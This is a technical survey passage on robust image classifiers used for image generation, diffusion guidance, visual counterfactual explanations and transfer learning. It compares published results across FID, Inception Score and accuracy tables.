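Gradient ascent from the same starting point always ends at the same picture, so variety has to come from the start. Santurkar and colleagues calculated the mean μ and covariance Σ of the pixels in each class's training images, then drew a random seed from the matching normal distribution:

x₀ ~ N(μ_y, Σ_y)

A seed for class y has roughly the right colors in roughly the right places, but no clear object. PGD then lowered the cross-entropy loss for class y while keeping the image within an ℓ2 distance of 40 from the seed. For ImageNet this took 60 steps of length 1. Kaur and colleagues used the same distance limit. It allows changes that are easy to see, but the picture probably keeps much of the seed's color layout as the classifier's gradients add shapes and textures.

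The main competitors at the time were generative adversarial networks (GANs), which train a generator to fool a second network that is trained to distinguish generated images from real ones. BigGAN was the best of them on ImageNet. In the table, higher Inception Scores and lower FIDs are better.

| Images | CIFAR-10, Inception Score | ImageNet, Inception Score | ImageNet, FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real training images | 11.2 | 331.9 | – |
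| BigGAN | 9.22 | 233.1 | 7.4 |
| WGAN-GP, an earlier GAN | 8.4 | 11.6 | – |
| Robust classifier | 7.5 | 259.0 | 36.0 |

On ImageNet, the robust classifier beat BigGAN by one measure and lost badly by the other. Both measures use Inception, a standard image classifier, but in different ways. *Activation Maximization Generative Adversarial Nets* (2017) gives the formula for the Inception Score:

exp( E[ KL( p(y | x) ‖ p(y) ) ] )

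Here p(y | x) is Inception's class probabilities for one generated image, p(y) is their average over all generated images, and KL measures how far apart the two distributions are. The score is high when Inception classifies each image with high confidence and the images cover many classes. With 1,000 classes, it ranges from 1 to 1,000. A generator that produced only one perfect picture per class would get the maximum score. FID would penalize that generator for its lack of variety, because it compares the mean and covariance of Inception's internal activations for generated and real images. It also penalizes colors and textures that real photographs don't have.

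Santurkar and colleagues point out that their pictures are essentially adversarial examples, since PGD made them by raising a classifier's confidence. Adversarial examples often transfer to other networks, so Inception is likely to be very confident too. *A Note on the Inception Score* (2018) shows how far this can go. Slightly altering a GAN's images raised their score to 900.15, far above that of real photographs, although they looked no more natural than before. FID is therefore the better guide here, and by that measure the robust classifier was well behind BigGAN. (Joint training of the energy has since brought robust classifiers much closer to specialized generators, as Yin and colleagues showed.)

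### Editing with the same gradient

Most of the editing tasks use the same ascent on a class score, with different starting points and limits.

*Inpainting* fills in a missing part of a picture. Santurkar and colleagues replaced a square patch with the image's average color and then minimized

L(x′, y) + λ‖(x − x′) ⊙ (1 − m)‖₂

where the mask m is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The first term draws features of the class, and the second penalizes changes outside the patch. The method needs the correct label, but the classifier can usually guess it from the damaged picture. Some of the failures were plausible pictures that differed from the original, while others were plainly wrong.

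To translate between two kinds of image, such as horses and zebras or summer and winter scenes, one can train a robust classifier on just those two kinds and then change an image to raise its score for the other kind. This adds whatever distinguishes the two sets of photographs, which may not be the animal. A classifier trained against ℓ∞ attacks seemed to associate horses with blue sky, and using it to edit photographs of zebras didn't produce convincing horses.

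*Super-resolution* starts from a small image enlarged into visible blocks and raises the classifier's score for its class, while keeping the result close to the enlarged image. The results looked sharper than those from bicubic interpolation, especially in the parts that identify the object. Their pixel accuracy was only slightly better, with a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 21.53 decibels against 21.30, or about 5% less squared error.

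A user can also start from a hand-drawn sketch and pick a class, and PGD fills in realistic details while keeping the main lines. For finer control, the user can choose a single activation in the next-to-last layer and maximize it inside a marked region, which adds grass or sky there. (Researchers also make such edits to explain a classifier's decisions.)

Santurkar and colleagues showed randomly selected results for many of these tasks, but they didn't ask people to rate them. The examples are good evidence that the same gradient can be used for many tasks, but weaker evidence that it does any of them as well as a specialized method.

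### Guiding a diffusion model

Diffusion models soon overtook GANs, and they offered a different use for a classifier's gradient. A diffusion model learns from training images mixed with Gaussian noise:

x_t = √α_t · x₀ + √(1 − α_t) · ε

A larger t means a smaller α_t and a noisier image. The network learns to predict the noise ε, and its prediction also gives an estimate of the score of images at that noise level. To generate an image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little of the noise at a time.

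Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, introduced *classifier guidance* to steer this process toward a class. At every step they add a classifier's gradient to the diffusion model's score:

score of p(x | y) = ∇ₓ log p(x) + s · ∇ₓ log p(y | x)

With s = 1 this is Bayes' rule. A larger s corresponds, at a given noise level, to a density proportional to p(x) · p(y | x)ˢ, which favors images to which the classifier gives a high probability of the target class. Suppose two images are equally probable under p(x), but the classifier gives the target class a probability of 0.9 for one and 0.45 for the other. The first is twice as likely to appear with s = 1 and eight times as likely with s = 3. Raising s therefore makes individual images look more like the class but reduces the variety of the whole set.

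Why is a standard classifier a poor guide? One problem is noise. Vaeth, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers*, found that a classifier trained on clean faces fell to random guessing before a quarter of the noising steps were over. Its gradients also changed erratically from one step to the next. Dhariwal and Nichol avoided this by training their classifier on noisy images. (Vaeth and colleagues call such a classifier "robust", though it has no adversarial training.)

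Even a noise-trained classifier learns only to give the right probabilities, which constrains its gradient loosely. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (Kawar, Ganz and Elad, 2022) supports this with the logit shift, but that argument doesn't work here because the shift cancels out of log p(y | x). Srinivas and Fleuret's wave is a better argument, since a wave too small to affect the classifier's accuracy can still dominate its gradient.

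*Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022) points out that guided sampling resembles an adversarial attack on an image classifier. The Inception network used to score the images is also an image classifier, so guidance could improve the scores without improving the images.

### Adversarially robust guidance

Kawar and colleagues adversarially trained a classifier for this purpose. They added diffusion noise to each ImageNet image, then ran up to seven PGD steps within an ℓ2 distance of 0.5. They stopped each attack as soon as the classifier made a mistake, because the noise and the full attack together could overwhelm the classifier early in training. Spread evenly over a 128 by 128 pixel image, the perturbation would change each color value by less than one of its 256 levels, but the gradients still followed the objects more clearly than those of Dhariwal and Nichol's classifier.

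The next table compares the methods using 50,000 generated images from each. Precision is the share of generated images that fall within the range of real ones, and recall is the share of real images that fall within the range of generated ones.

| Guidance | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.91 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Noise-trained classifier | 2.97 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Noise-trained and adversarially trained classifier | 2.85 | 0.82 | 0.56 |

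Guidance of any kind brought most of the improvement in FID, and adversarial training added little. On CIFAR-10, the best FIDs were 7.62 and 7.58. The difference may be small partly because the diffusion model's own score points toward realistic images, so it can remove some of the noise that a poor classifier's gradients add.

People also preferred the images guided by the robust classifier, by a modest margin. In a survey with 200 pairs of images, 40.4% of 5,018 answers favored them, 32.4% favored the other classifier's images, and the rest were undecided. But the survey used each classifier at the guidance scale that gave it the best FID, s = 1 for the robust classifier and s = 0.5 for the other. Stronger guidance makes each image more typical of its class but reduces variety, and people who see one pair at a time can't notice that loss. Some of the preference may therefore come from the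 scale. With both classifiers at s = 1, the robust one still had slightly higher precision (0.82 against 0.80) and recall (0.56 against 0.53).

A guidance scale of 1 worked best for Kawar and colleagues, who regard this as agreeing with theory. However, their diffusion model was already conditioned on the class label, so under Bayes' rule it should need no extra guidance.

### Refining the output of other generators

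*BIGRoC* (Ganz and Elad, 2021) had earlier used a robust classifier after generation instead of during it. It runs PGD on a generated image toward the intended class, staying within a small ℓ2 distance of the original. If the image has no label, BIGRoC uses the class the classifier predicts. It needs only the generator's output, so it works with any generator.

| Generator | FID before | FID after |
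|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, variational auto-encoder | 152.04 | 88.68 |
| CIFAR-10, simple GAN with class labels | 29.26 | 8.89 |
| CIFAR-10, BigGAN | 7.45 | 6.79 |
| ImageNet at 128 pixels, guided diffusion | 2.97 | 2.53 |
| ImageNet at 256 pixels, guided diffusion | 3.94 | 3.63 |

The gains are largest for weak generators because their images have the most to correct. In the fourth row, Ganz and Elad started from the output of Dhariwal and Nichol's guided model and reached a lower FID than Kawar and colleagues later did with robust guidance.

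In the same experiment, a standard ResNet-50 worsened the FID to 3.19, while the diffusion model's own noise-trained guide improved it to 2.77. This is good evidence that robust gradients help with an already strong generator. With a weaker GAN on CIFAR-10, however, even a standard classifier lowered the FID from 22.32 to 19.71. Robust classifiers lowered it further, to between 18.79 and 15.87, with the best result from the largest training budget.

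In another survey, people chose which image in each pair looked better. They preferred the refined image in 83 of 100 pairs and the original in 12. BIGRoC mainly sharpens edges and textures and raises contrast, so a plain sharpening filter might also have won some of those votes, but the survey didn't include one.

### Robust guidance after classifier-free guidance

Most class-conditional diffusion models no longer need a separate classifier. In *classifier-free guidance*, the diffusion model learns to estimate the score both with and without a label, and the sampler combines the two:

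∇ log p(x) + s · (∇ log p(x | y) − ∇ log p(x))

By Bayes' rule, the difference in brackets is ∇ log p(y | x), which Ganz and colleagues used as a training target for classifiers. The guide is now a generative model, so its gradient tends to point toward realistic changes without adversarial training.

An external classifier still has some advantages. Kawar and colleagues note that it can add new classes without retraining the diffusion model and combine several classes in one image. Researchers also use classifier guidance in protein and molecular design. *Adversarial Flow Models* (2025) builds both kinds of guidance into a newer type of generator.

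Even there, adversarial training has alternatives. Vaeth and colleagues guided diffusion models with classifiers trained only on clean images. They applied the classifier to the diffusion model's estimate of the finished picture and averaged the gradients over many steps. This made the gradients nearly as stable as those of a noise-trained classifier but used much more memory. However, *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance* (2024) proves that guidance with off-the-shelf networks is more sensitive to adversarial gradients, so a robust classifier could still be useful.

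Bojan, Sellam and colleagues compared a robust classifier with a model of the score in *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching*. They used flow matching, in which a network learns a velocity that carries random noise to an image. The learned velocity is imperfect, so the images come out slightly wrong. Running the flow backward from real photographs gives intermediate points that would lead to perfect images, and a correction model can push new samples toward those points.

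One of the two correction models is an adversarially trained classifier that distinguishes the generator's intermediate points from those obtained by running backward. During sampling, the classifier's gradient is used to move the generator's points toward the backward ones. On CIFAR-10, one correction lowered the FID from 4.34 to 3.57, and five lowered it to 3.47. Without adversarial training, the gradients were unstable and extra corrections didn't help consistently.

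The other correction model estimates a score directly, and it was simpler and slightly better than the robust classifier. It reached 3.45 with one correction and 3.37 with eleven, and each correction needed one network evaluation instead of two, so Bojan and colleagues used only the score model on ImageNet. Robust gradients still work as a guide. The classifier did better when they applied a single correction at any step except the last, where the score model seems to remove leftover noise.

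### Pictures from networks that are not robust

*Direct Ascent Synthesis* (Fort and Whitaker, 2025) shows that a model's gradients can generate images even when the model isn't robust. It uses CLIP, which turns images and captions into vectors that can be compared. Standard versions of CLIP are easy to fool with small perturbations. Given a caption, the method searches for an image whose vector points in the same direction as the caption's.

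Ordinary gradient ascent on the pixels produced static. They instead wrote the image as a sum of pictures P_r at many resolutions, from 1 by 1 to 224 by 224 pixels, each enlarged to full size:

image = ½ + ½ tanh( Σ_r enlarge(P_r) )

The tanh keeps the pixel values between 0 and 1. The method adjusted all the components at once for 100 steps, averaging the gradient over three CLIP models and 32 randomly shifted, noisy copies of the image. This produced recognizable volcanoes, city streets and national flags. The method also recovered a photograph's main contents and style from its vector of only 512 numbers.

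Optimizing components at different resolutions greatly amplifies the smooth part of the gradient, even when static dominates the gradient itself. If enlarging a picture simply copies each value into a square block, a value in the 4 by 4 component covers 56 × 56 = 3,136 pixels, and its gradient is the sum of theirs. When every pixel in the block has a gradient of 1, the sum is 3,136, so one step brightens the whole block 3,136 times as much as ordinary ascent would. When the gradients alternate between +10 and −10, they cancel and the block doesn't change. The static remains only in the finest components, where it isn't amplified this way.

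But this prior can't supply the content. The same procedure produces a volcano for one caption and a flag for another, and only CLIP's gradient differs. Fort and Whitaker also found that some CLIP models were particularly bad at generating images for no obvious reason, so the prior isn't enough with every network. However, using shifts, noise and several models without the multiple resolutions produced some structure but no coherent picture. The network appears to supply the content, while the optimizer suppresses patterns people can't interpret.

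Fort and Whitaker also report that their images have the same balance of coarse and fine detail as natural photographs. This is weak evidence about CLIP, because adding random patterns at all these resolutions would also produce more coarse detail than fine.

Robustness is therefore not necessary for generating recognizable images, but without it the optimization has to rely more on priors. The robust method also uses a prior, in its class-wise seeds, although Engstrom and colleagues got recognizable features from robust networks starting from plain noise. In a more direct comparison by Feather and colleagues, a smoothness prior made a standard network's metamers easier to recognize, but adversarial training helped more.

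Fort and Whitaker report neither FID nor Inception Score, so it is unknown how their images compare in quality with those of Santurkar and colleagues. The two sets of images also differ in more than the robustness of the models, because CLIP was trained on captioned web images and Santurkar and colleagues' classifier was trained on ImageNet. A fairer experiment would generate images from a standard and a robust version of the same network, each with and without the multiple resolutions.

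Fort and Whitaker suggest that a model's ability to generate images might serve as a proxy for its robustness. Their own results count against this, because the CLIP models they used to generate images of volcanoes are still easy to fool.

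## Visual counterfactual explanations

Santurkar and colleagues edited photographs by raising a class score, and the edits also revealed what their classifier associated with each class, such as blue sky with horses. A *visual counterfactual explanation* uses this kind of edit to explain a decision, by finding the smallest realistic change to an image that makes the classifier give another chosen answer. For example, it could show a doctor how an X-ray would have to look for a classifier to change its diagnosis.

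### Valid, close and realistic

A counterfactual has to be *valid*, meaning that the classifier assigns it to the target class with high confidence. It also has to be *close* to the original and *realistic*. Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, define the counterfactual of an image x for target class t as

argmax over z of p(t | z), with ‖z − x‖₂ ≤ ε

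where every pixel value in z stays between 0 and 1. This is also the definition of a targeted adversarial attack. On a standard classifier, a tiny ε is enough to reach high confidence, so the result is valid and close. But a photograph of a dog that the classifier now calls a cat still looks like a dog, perhaps with faint static. It isn't a realistic picture of a cat.

"Realistic" therefore has to mean realistic as a picture of the target class. In a user study in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues, 2022), participants called 52.2% of the images from one editing method realistic, the highest share of the three methods compared, but saw meaningful features of the target class in only 38.7%. Some of that method's images had hardly changed from the originals.

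A tiny perturbation doesn't change a robust classifier's prediction, so the search for a counterfactual has to go further, and the classifier's gradients lead it toward visible features of the target class. The resulting image is more realistic but less close to the original. The quality of the counterfactuals also depends on how robust the classifier is. In *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space* (Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues, 2022), CIFAR-10 networks trained with an ℓ2 budget of 0.1 weren't robust enough for good counterfactuals. Budgets from 0.25 to 0.75 gave similar results, and a budget of 1.0 produced more artifacts.

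### Robustness away from the data

Adversarial training constrains a classifier only near its training images. Elsewhere it can still be very confident without good reason, so a counterfactual might reach high confidence before it shows anything of the target class. Augustin, Meinke and Hein tried to prevent this with a method called RATIO, which adds a second term to the adversarial training loss:

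E_in[ max L(y, z) ] + λ E_out[ max L(uniform, z) ]

The first term is ordinary adversarial training. The second trains the classifier to give every class the same probability on unrelated images, even when an attack has altered them to raise its confidence. For CIFAR-10, the unrelated images came from a collection of 80 million small web pictures.

| CIFAR-10 training | Accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2, 0.5 | Average confidence on unrelated images |
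|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.2% | 0% | 62.0% |
| Adversarial, budget 0.5 | 90.8% | 70.4% | 55.8% |
| RATIO, budget 0.25 | 93.5% | 70.5% | 33.9% |

RATIO matched the robustness of adversarial training and lost less accuracy, though the extra images may account for some of this. Its counterfactuals for CIFAR-10 photographs looked much like those from adversarial training. The clearest difference appeared when the search started from unrelated images. In that case, the adversarially trained network became very confident before strong class features were visible. RATIO's main benefit for explanations is therefore that its confidence better indicates whether the picture shows the class.

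### The choice of norm

On ImageNet, limiting the ℓ2 distance produced changes all over the picture, including the background. Boreiko and colleagues replaced it with the ℓ1.5 norm. To see why this helps, suppose g is the gradient of the target class's log-probability. Ignoring the limits on pixel values, the small change δ that raises this log-probability most for a given ℓp length has

|δᵢ| proportional to |gᵢ|^(1/(p−1))

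The exponent is 1 for ℓ2 and 2 for ℓ1.5. If the gradient is 3 at a pixel on the object and 1 at a pixel in the background, the ℓ2 search changes the object pixel three times as much as the background pixel, and the ℓ1.5 search changes it nine times as much. As p approaches 1, nearly all of the change goes to the pixels with the largest gradients. In practice, the ℓ1 counterfactuals had single pixels with extreme colors.

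PGD needs a way to project an image back into the permitted set, and no efficient projection is available for ℓ1.5. Boreiko and colleagues therefore adapted the *Frank–Wolfe* method:

1. Compute the gradient of the target's log-probability at the current image x.
2. Find the permitted image s that lies farthest in the direction of the gradient.
3. Replace x with (1 − γ)x + γs, where γ is between 0 and 1.

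Every point on the line between two permitted images is also permitted, so the search needs no projection. Their version adjusts γ as it runs and, with 75 steps, reached a higher average log-probability than any fixed schedule they tried.

They then asked 18 machine-learning researchers to judge counterfactuals for 94 target images. The table gives the share of positive answers.

| Norm | Realistic | Meaningful features of the target class | Subtle but understandable |
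|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 23.5% | 37.5% | 34.7% |
| ℓ1.5 | 38.2% | 63.1% | 49.1% |
| ℓ2 | 33.8% | 64.0% | 41.5% |

The ℓ1.5 norm did better than ℓ2 on realism and subtlety, and about as well on meaningful features. But most answers didn't describe the ℓ1.5 images as realistic.

### Spurious features in ImageNet

An unrealistic counterfactual can still be useful for finding mistakes. When Boreiko and colleagues changed photographs toward the class "Granny Smith", an apple variety, text-like shapes kept appearing. They checked the 1,300 training images of the class and found watermarks on 90, 53 of them from the picture agency iStockphoto. They added the iStockphoto watermark to the test images and measured precision, the share of images a network labels "Granny Smith" that belong to the class. Precision fell from 61.1% to 43.8% for the robust network, from 90.3% to 53.2% for a standard ResNet-50,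 and from 90.3% to 68.3% for a much more accurate network trained on additional data.

They found a similar problem with sharks. Changing a photograph of a coral reef toward "tiger shark" added a shark, but changing it toward "white shark" added a grid of bars. Many training photographs of white sharks show parts of the cages that protect divers.

The watermark test is better evidence than the user ratings because it checks whether the explanation is faithful as well as readable. The counterfactuals suggested that text would make networks classify images as apples, and adding text had that effect even on networks that weren't used to generate them. But the search still requires a robust classifier, and the one used here was only 57.5% accurate on ImageNet.

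### The cone projection

Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues wanted to explain non-robust classifiers, which are more accurate. Their method, DVCE, adds noise to a photograph up to the halfway point of a diffusion process, then removes it. At each step, classifier guidance moves the image toward the target class, while a penalty on ℓ1 distance keeps it close to the original. With a standard transformer as the guide, this produced almost no visible change, even though the method applied the classifier to an estimate of the noise-free image.

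They therefore brought in a robust classifier as a helper. Let v be the gradient of the classifier they want to explain and w the helper's gradient, both scaled to length 1. If the angle between them is at most 30°, DVCE follows w. Otherwise it follows the nearest direction to w on the edge of a 30° cone around v:

u = cos 30° · v + sin 30° · w⊥

Here w⊥ is the part of w at right angles to v, rescaled to length 1. When the two gradients are at right angles, u is about 0.87v + 0.5w.

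The picture may therefore explain the helper rather than the classifier it is meant to explain. In *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*, Farid, Schrodi and colleagues (2023) found that the two gradients were more than 60° apart in 97.73% of cases, so the projection was almost always active. Images made with the projection also looked much like those made with the helper alone. Although v has the larger weight in u, most of the visible change could come from w, because a standard classifier's gradient looks mostly like noise, which the diffusion model tends to remove.

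Väth, Frühwald and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, tested this with a randomly weighted network, whose gradients contain no information about what any class looks like. With the cone projection, five other classifiers (one of them the helper) each assigned between 14% and 23% of the resulting images to the target class. Without it, the figures were between 0% and 4%, so the helper had supplied features of the target class by itself.

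Väth and colleagues suggest discarding any image that the explained classifier doesn't assign to the target class. This would remove all the random network's images, but it isn't enough for a trained standard classifier, because static from v could change its prediction while the helper supplies the features people see.

Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues anticipated the objection and point out that u is always within 30° of v, so a small enough step along u always raises the explained classifier's confidence in the target. This is true, but it would be true for any w, even an unrelated image. They also tried three robust helpers with three standard classifiers, and changing the helper made no more difference than changing the random seed. The images are therefore unlikely to depend on the quirks of one helper, but all three helpers may have learned similar features.

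The apple examples are better evidence that the explained classifier matters. The robust network's own counterfactuals for "Granny Smith" contained text, but the text was absent when the same network served as the helper for two standard classifiers. The helper and the explained classifier therefore both seem to influence the pictures, so it is risky to attribute any particular feature to the explained classifier.

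### Perceptual geodesics

*Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) also uses a robust network to explain standard classifiers, but uses it to measure distance. An image generator g turns a vector z, called a latent code, into a picture. The method searches for a path of latent codes along which the picture changes smoothly from the original to a counterfactual.

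The distance between neighboring pictures depends on how much they change the activations of a robust ResNet-50. If h_k(x) is the vector of N_k activations in layer k, a small step dx has squared length

Σ_k (1/N_k) ‖J_k dx‖²

where J_k is the matrix of derivatives of h_k with respect to the pixels. Changes that the robust network barely responds to count for little, and visible changes to the object should count for more. For a path z₀, …, z_T, the method minimizes an energy proportional to

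Σᵢ Σ_k (1/N_k) ‖h_k(g(zᵢ₊₁)) − h_k(g(zᵢ))‖²

Squaring the differences penalizes sudden jumps. If an activation has to change by 10 over five steps, equal steps contribute 5 × 2² = 20, while a single jump contributes 100. A path that minimizes this energy approximates a *geodesic*, the equivalent of a straight line on a curved surface.

The search starts with a path from the original image to any example of the target class and first adjusts only the points between them. It then lets the endpoint move too, and adds the explained classifier's loss to the energy. Occasionally, it shortens the path by ending it at the point closest to the original that the classifier already assigns to the target class. For a cat, the path might first end at an unrelated dog, then gradually shorten until it ends at a dog in a similar pose.

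Zaher and colleagues compared this method with four others that search the latent space of a generator. REVISE penalizes pixel distance, and VSGD has no distance penalty. RSGD and RSGD-C both take the shape of the latent space into account, RSGD using pixel distances and RSGD-C using features of the classifier being explained. The table gives the results for animal photographs. R-LPIPS is LPIPS with adversarially trained features, and R-FID is a robust version of FID. Lower values are better in every column except the last.

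| Method | FID | R-FID | LPIPS | R-LPIPS | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVISE | 18.5 | 50.1 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 98% |
| VSGD | 23.5 | 46.7 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 92% |
| RSGD | 12.9 | 37.8 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 96% |
| RSGD-C | 12.7 | 28.3 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 94% |
| Perceptual geodesics | 8.3 | 9.1 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 95% |

All five methods changed the classifier's answer about equally well, so the advantage is in realism and closeness. The robust measures probably favor a method that minimizes distances in robust features, but ordinary FID and LPIPS also improved. Some of the improvement may come from starting with a real example of the target class, which the other methods don't do.

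In a separate comparison, Zaher and colleagues better isolated the effect of robust features by drawing paths between the same pairs of pictures with features from either a standard or a robust ResNet-50. The standard features produced fading and abrupt changes of class, while the robust ones gave smoother transitions. However, the evidence consists of example pictures and concerns the quality of the path. The explained classifier affects the counterfactual mainly by determining where the path can end, so the generator and the robust network still strongly influence which features change along the way.

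### Diffusion without a robust network

Simply adding a standard classifier's gradient to a diffusion model often isn't enough to produce good counterfactuals, even though the diffusion model is a strong image prior. When Väth and colleagues removed the cone projection from DVCE, 83% of the images generated for ConvNeXt, a standard convolutional network, still changed its prediction. But four other classifiers assigned only 1–20% of these images to the target class, so most were probably adversarial examples.

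The quality of a counterfactual can also depend on whether the change adds or removes features. *Generating Realistic Counterfactuals for Retinal Fundus and OCT Images using Diffusion Models* (2023) reports that a plain classifier could guide a diffusion model to remove signs of disease from pictures of the retina, but when it guided the model to add them to healthy eyes, the lesions were hardly noticeable. A robust classifier or the cone projection produced more realistic changes.

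More elaborate diffusion methods work without a robust network. Farid and colleagues compare the gradient of the classifier being explained with the difference between the diffusion model's scores with and without the target label. They keep the gradient only in parts of the image where the two directions roughly agree, usually within 45–50°. For a standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet, this gave an FID of 14.0, compared with 23.9 for DVCE, and both methods changed the classifier's answer for about 83–84% of images. However, their images were farther from the originals, with an average ℓ2 distance of 42, compared with 24 for DVCE.

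*DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023) adjusts the starting noise and text conditioning of Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from captions, until the classifier gives the target answer. Users preferred its results to DVCE's in 59.5% of cases and preferred DVCE's in 18.1%. *MaskDiME* (2026) uses classifier gradients to restrict where a diffusion model may edit, again with no additional training.

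Realistic counterfactuals therefore do not require robustness, but a strong prior, like a robust helper, can introduce changes that do not come from the classifier being explained. DiG-IN, for example, begins by changing "dog" to "cat" in a caption of the photograph, so Stable Diffusion generates a cat before the classifier has any influence. Explaining a robust classifier with its own gradients avoids this problem because no other model is involved.

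For a standard classifier, the best safeguard is to test on other images what the counterfactual suggests. Farid and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 misclassified some young bald eagles, and that the counterfactuals for these images gave the birds the white heads of adults. They collected 50 similar photographs from the web, and the network misclassified 88% of them. The watermark experiment is better controlled, since it compares the same images with and without the suspected feature, but the eagle example shows that counterfactuals made without a robust network can also help researchers find real errors.

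## Transfer learning from robust representations

Robust ImageNet classifiers are less accurate than standard ones, but they are often better starting points for learning other tasks. Reusing a trained network for a new task is *transfer learning*, and it is most useful when the new task has few labeled images. There are two main ways to do it:

- **Fixed features:** the pretrained weights stay frozen. The network turns each new image into a vector h(x) of next-to-last-layer activations, and training fits only a new linear layer, Wh(x) + b. Another name for this is linear probing.
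- **Full-network fine-tuning:** the pretrained weights are only a starting point, and training on the new task adjusts all of them.

In 2019, Kornblith and colleagues found that more accurate ImageNet networks generally transfer better. Robust networks should therefore be at a disadvantage.

### Results on twelve datasets

*Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) compared standard ResNets of four sizes with robust ones trained at ℓ2 budgets from 0.01 to 5. Each accuracy in the table is for the best network of its kind, and the last column gives the budget that worked best with fixed features.

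| New task | Fixed features: standard | Robust | Fine-tuning: standard | Robust | Best ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 60.08% | 81.16% | 86.20% | 89.22% | 3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 81.29% | 95.50% | 97.72% | 98.70% | 3 |
| Cars | 44.54% | 51.35% | 91.37% | 91.37% | 0.05 |
| Aircraft | 38.52% | 44.24% | 86.19% | 86.26% | 0.05 |
| Food | 65.73% | 69.32% | 88.61% | 89.10% | 0.01 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 56.02% | 58.80% | 63.90% | 64.97% | 0.01 |
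| Caltech-101 (objects) | 90.01% | 92.54% | 94.85% | 95.67% | 0.25 |
| Birdsnap (birds) | 48.40% | 50.75% | 75.90% | 76.41% | 0.01 |
| Caltech-256 (objects) | 82.87% | 85.16% | 86.54% | 87.92% | 0.03 |
| Flowers | 91.83% | 92.05% | 97.13% | 96.94% | 0.01 |
| Pets | 91.92% | 92.08% | 94.43% | 94.36% | 0.03 |
| DTD (textures) | 70.32% | 70.38% | 76.11% | 77.05% | 0.03 |

With fixed features, the gains from robust pretraining were 14 and 21 percentage points on the two CIFAR datasets and at most 7 points elsewhere. Fine-tuning reduced them to about 3 points or less. A ResNet-50 trained with ε = 3 was 15 points more accurate than a standard one on CIFAR-10, even though it was 13 points less accurate on ImageNet. Robust starting weights also helped with locating and outlining objects in photographs.

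Some of the smaller gains may have little to do with robustness. On all ten non-CIFAR datasets, the best robust result with fixed features came from the widest network, trained with a perturbation budget ε of 0.25 or less. In that network, raising ε from 0 to 0.01 increased accuracy from 79.81% to 89.90% on CIFAR-10 and from 65.04% to 69.26% on Food. A perturbation of size 0.01, spread evenly over the image, would change each color value by less than a hundredth of one level. The same increase in ε added only 2.5 points on CIFAR-10 and nothing on Food in a ResNet-50. The training runs of the widest networks may therefore have differed in something besides ε. In a ResNet-50, the best nonzero ε raised accuracy by less than half a point on Food, SUN397 and Caltech-256.

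Across six other architectures, all trained with ε = 3, ImageNet accuracy almost perfectly predicted CIFAR-10 accuracy after fine-tuning (R² = 0.97). Salman and colleagues conclude that accuracy and robustness both help transfer, even though increasing one usually reduces the other.

### Image resolution and the best budget

The CIFAR images are much smaller than those in the other datasets, so Salman and colleagues enlarged them from 32 to 224 pixels across to use them with an ImageNet network. Each original pixel then covers about 49 new ones. If enlarging only copies pixels, any perturbation becomes seven times as long in the ℓ2 norm. A budget of 3 on the enlarged image then corresponds to about 0.43 on the original, close to the usual CIFAR-10 limit. In a sharp photograph, the same budget may be enough to alter details that distinguish one breed of dog from another, and a robust network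 learns to ignore those details.

To test this, the researchers shrank the images in all twelve datasets to 32 pixels and enlarged them again. Training a ResNet-50 with ε = 3 lowered fixed-feature accuracy on the original Pets photographs from 90.92% to 82.54%, but raised it on the rescaled ones from 53.98% to 69.43%. Larger values of ε also now worked better on the other datasets.

This suggests that the largest gains arise because standard features work badly on blurry, enlarged images, while robust features depend less on the missing detail. Fine-tuning lets a standard network adapt to the blur, and doing so reduced the best robust network's advantage on the shrunken Pets photographs to 1.4 points.

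### Transfer with few labels

In *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better*, Utrera, Kravitz and colleagues (2020) varied the number of training images for the new task. They fine-tuned the last nine convolutional layers and the final linear layer of two ResNet-50s, one standard and one adversarially trained with an ℓ2 budget of 3. Each cell gives the standard network's accuracy, then the robust network's.

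| New task | 100 images | 1,600 images | Full training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 23.5% / 37.9% | 62.1% / 77.8% | 95.3% / 96.0% |
| KMNIST (Japanese characters) | 34.3% / 51.8% | 74.1% / 85.0% | 98.1% / 98.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 48.5% / 51.9% | 79.7% / 83.8% | 95.4% / 95.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8.0% / 8.5% | 37.9% / 45.6% | 78.5% / 79.2% |

The advantage was largest for images unlike those in ImageNet and nearly disappeared with the full training sets. A network trained from scratch on all of SVHN did better than either, at 96.5%.

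All six datasets in this comparison consist of small, enlarged images, the setting in which Salman and colleagues also found the largest gains. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much a robust network would help someone with 100 sharp photographs. (The best budget also depends on more than resolution. Utrera and colleagues found that CIFAR images needed a smaller ℓ∞ budget than digits or clothing, perhaps because they have more in common with ImageNet photographs.)

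### Shape, texture and cleaner features

Utrera and colleagues suggest that robust networks transfer better because they rely more on shape and less on texture. They tested this on Stylized ImageNet, which gives photographs the textures of paintings but keeps the shapes. The robust network classified 20.1% of these images correctly and the standard one 11.4%. After fine-tuning, their accuracies rose to 64.2% and 36.1%.

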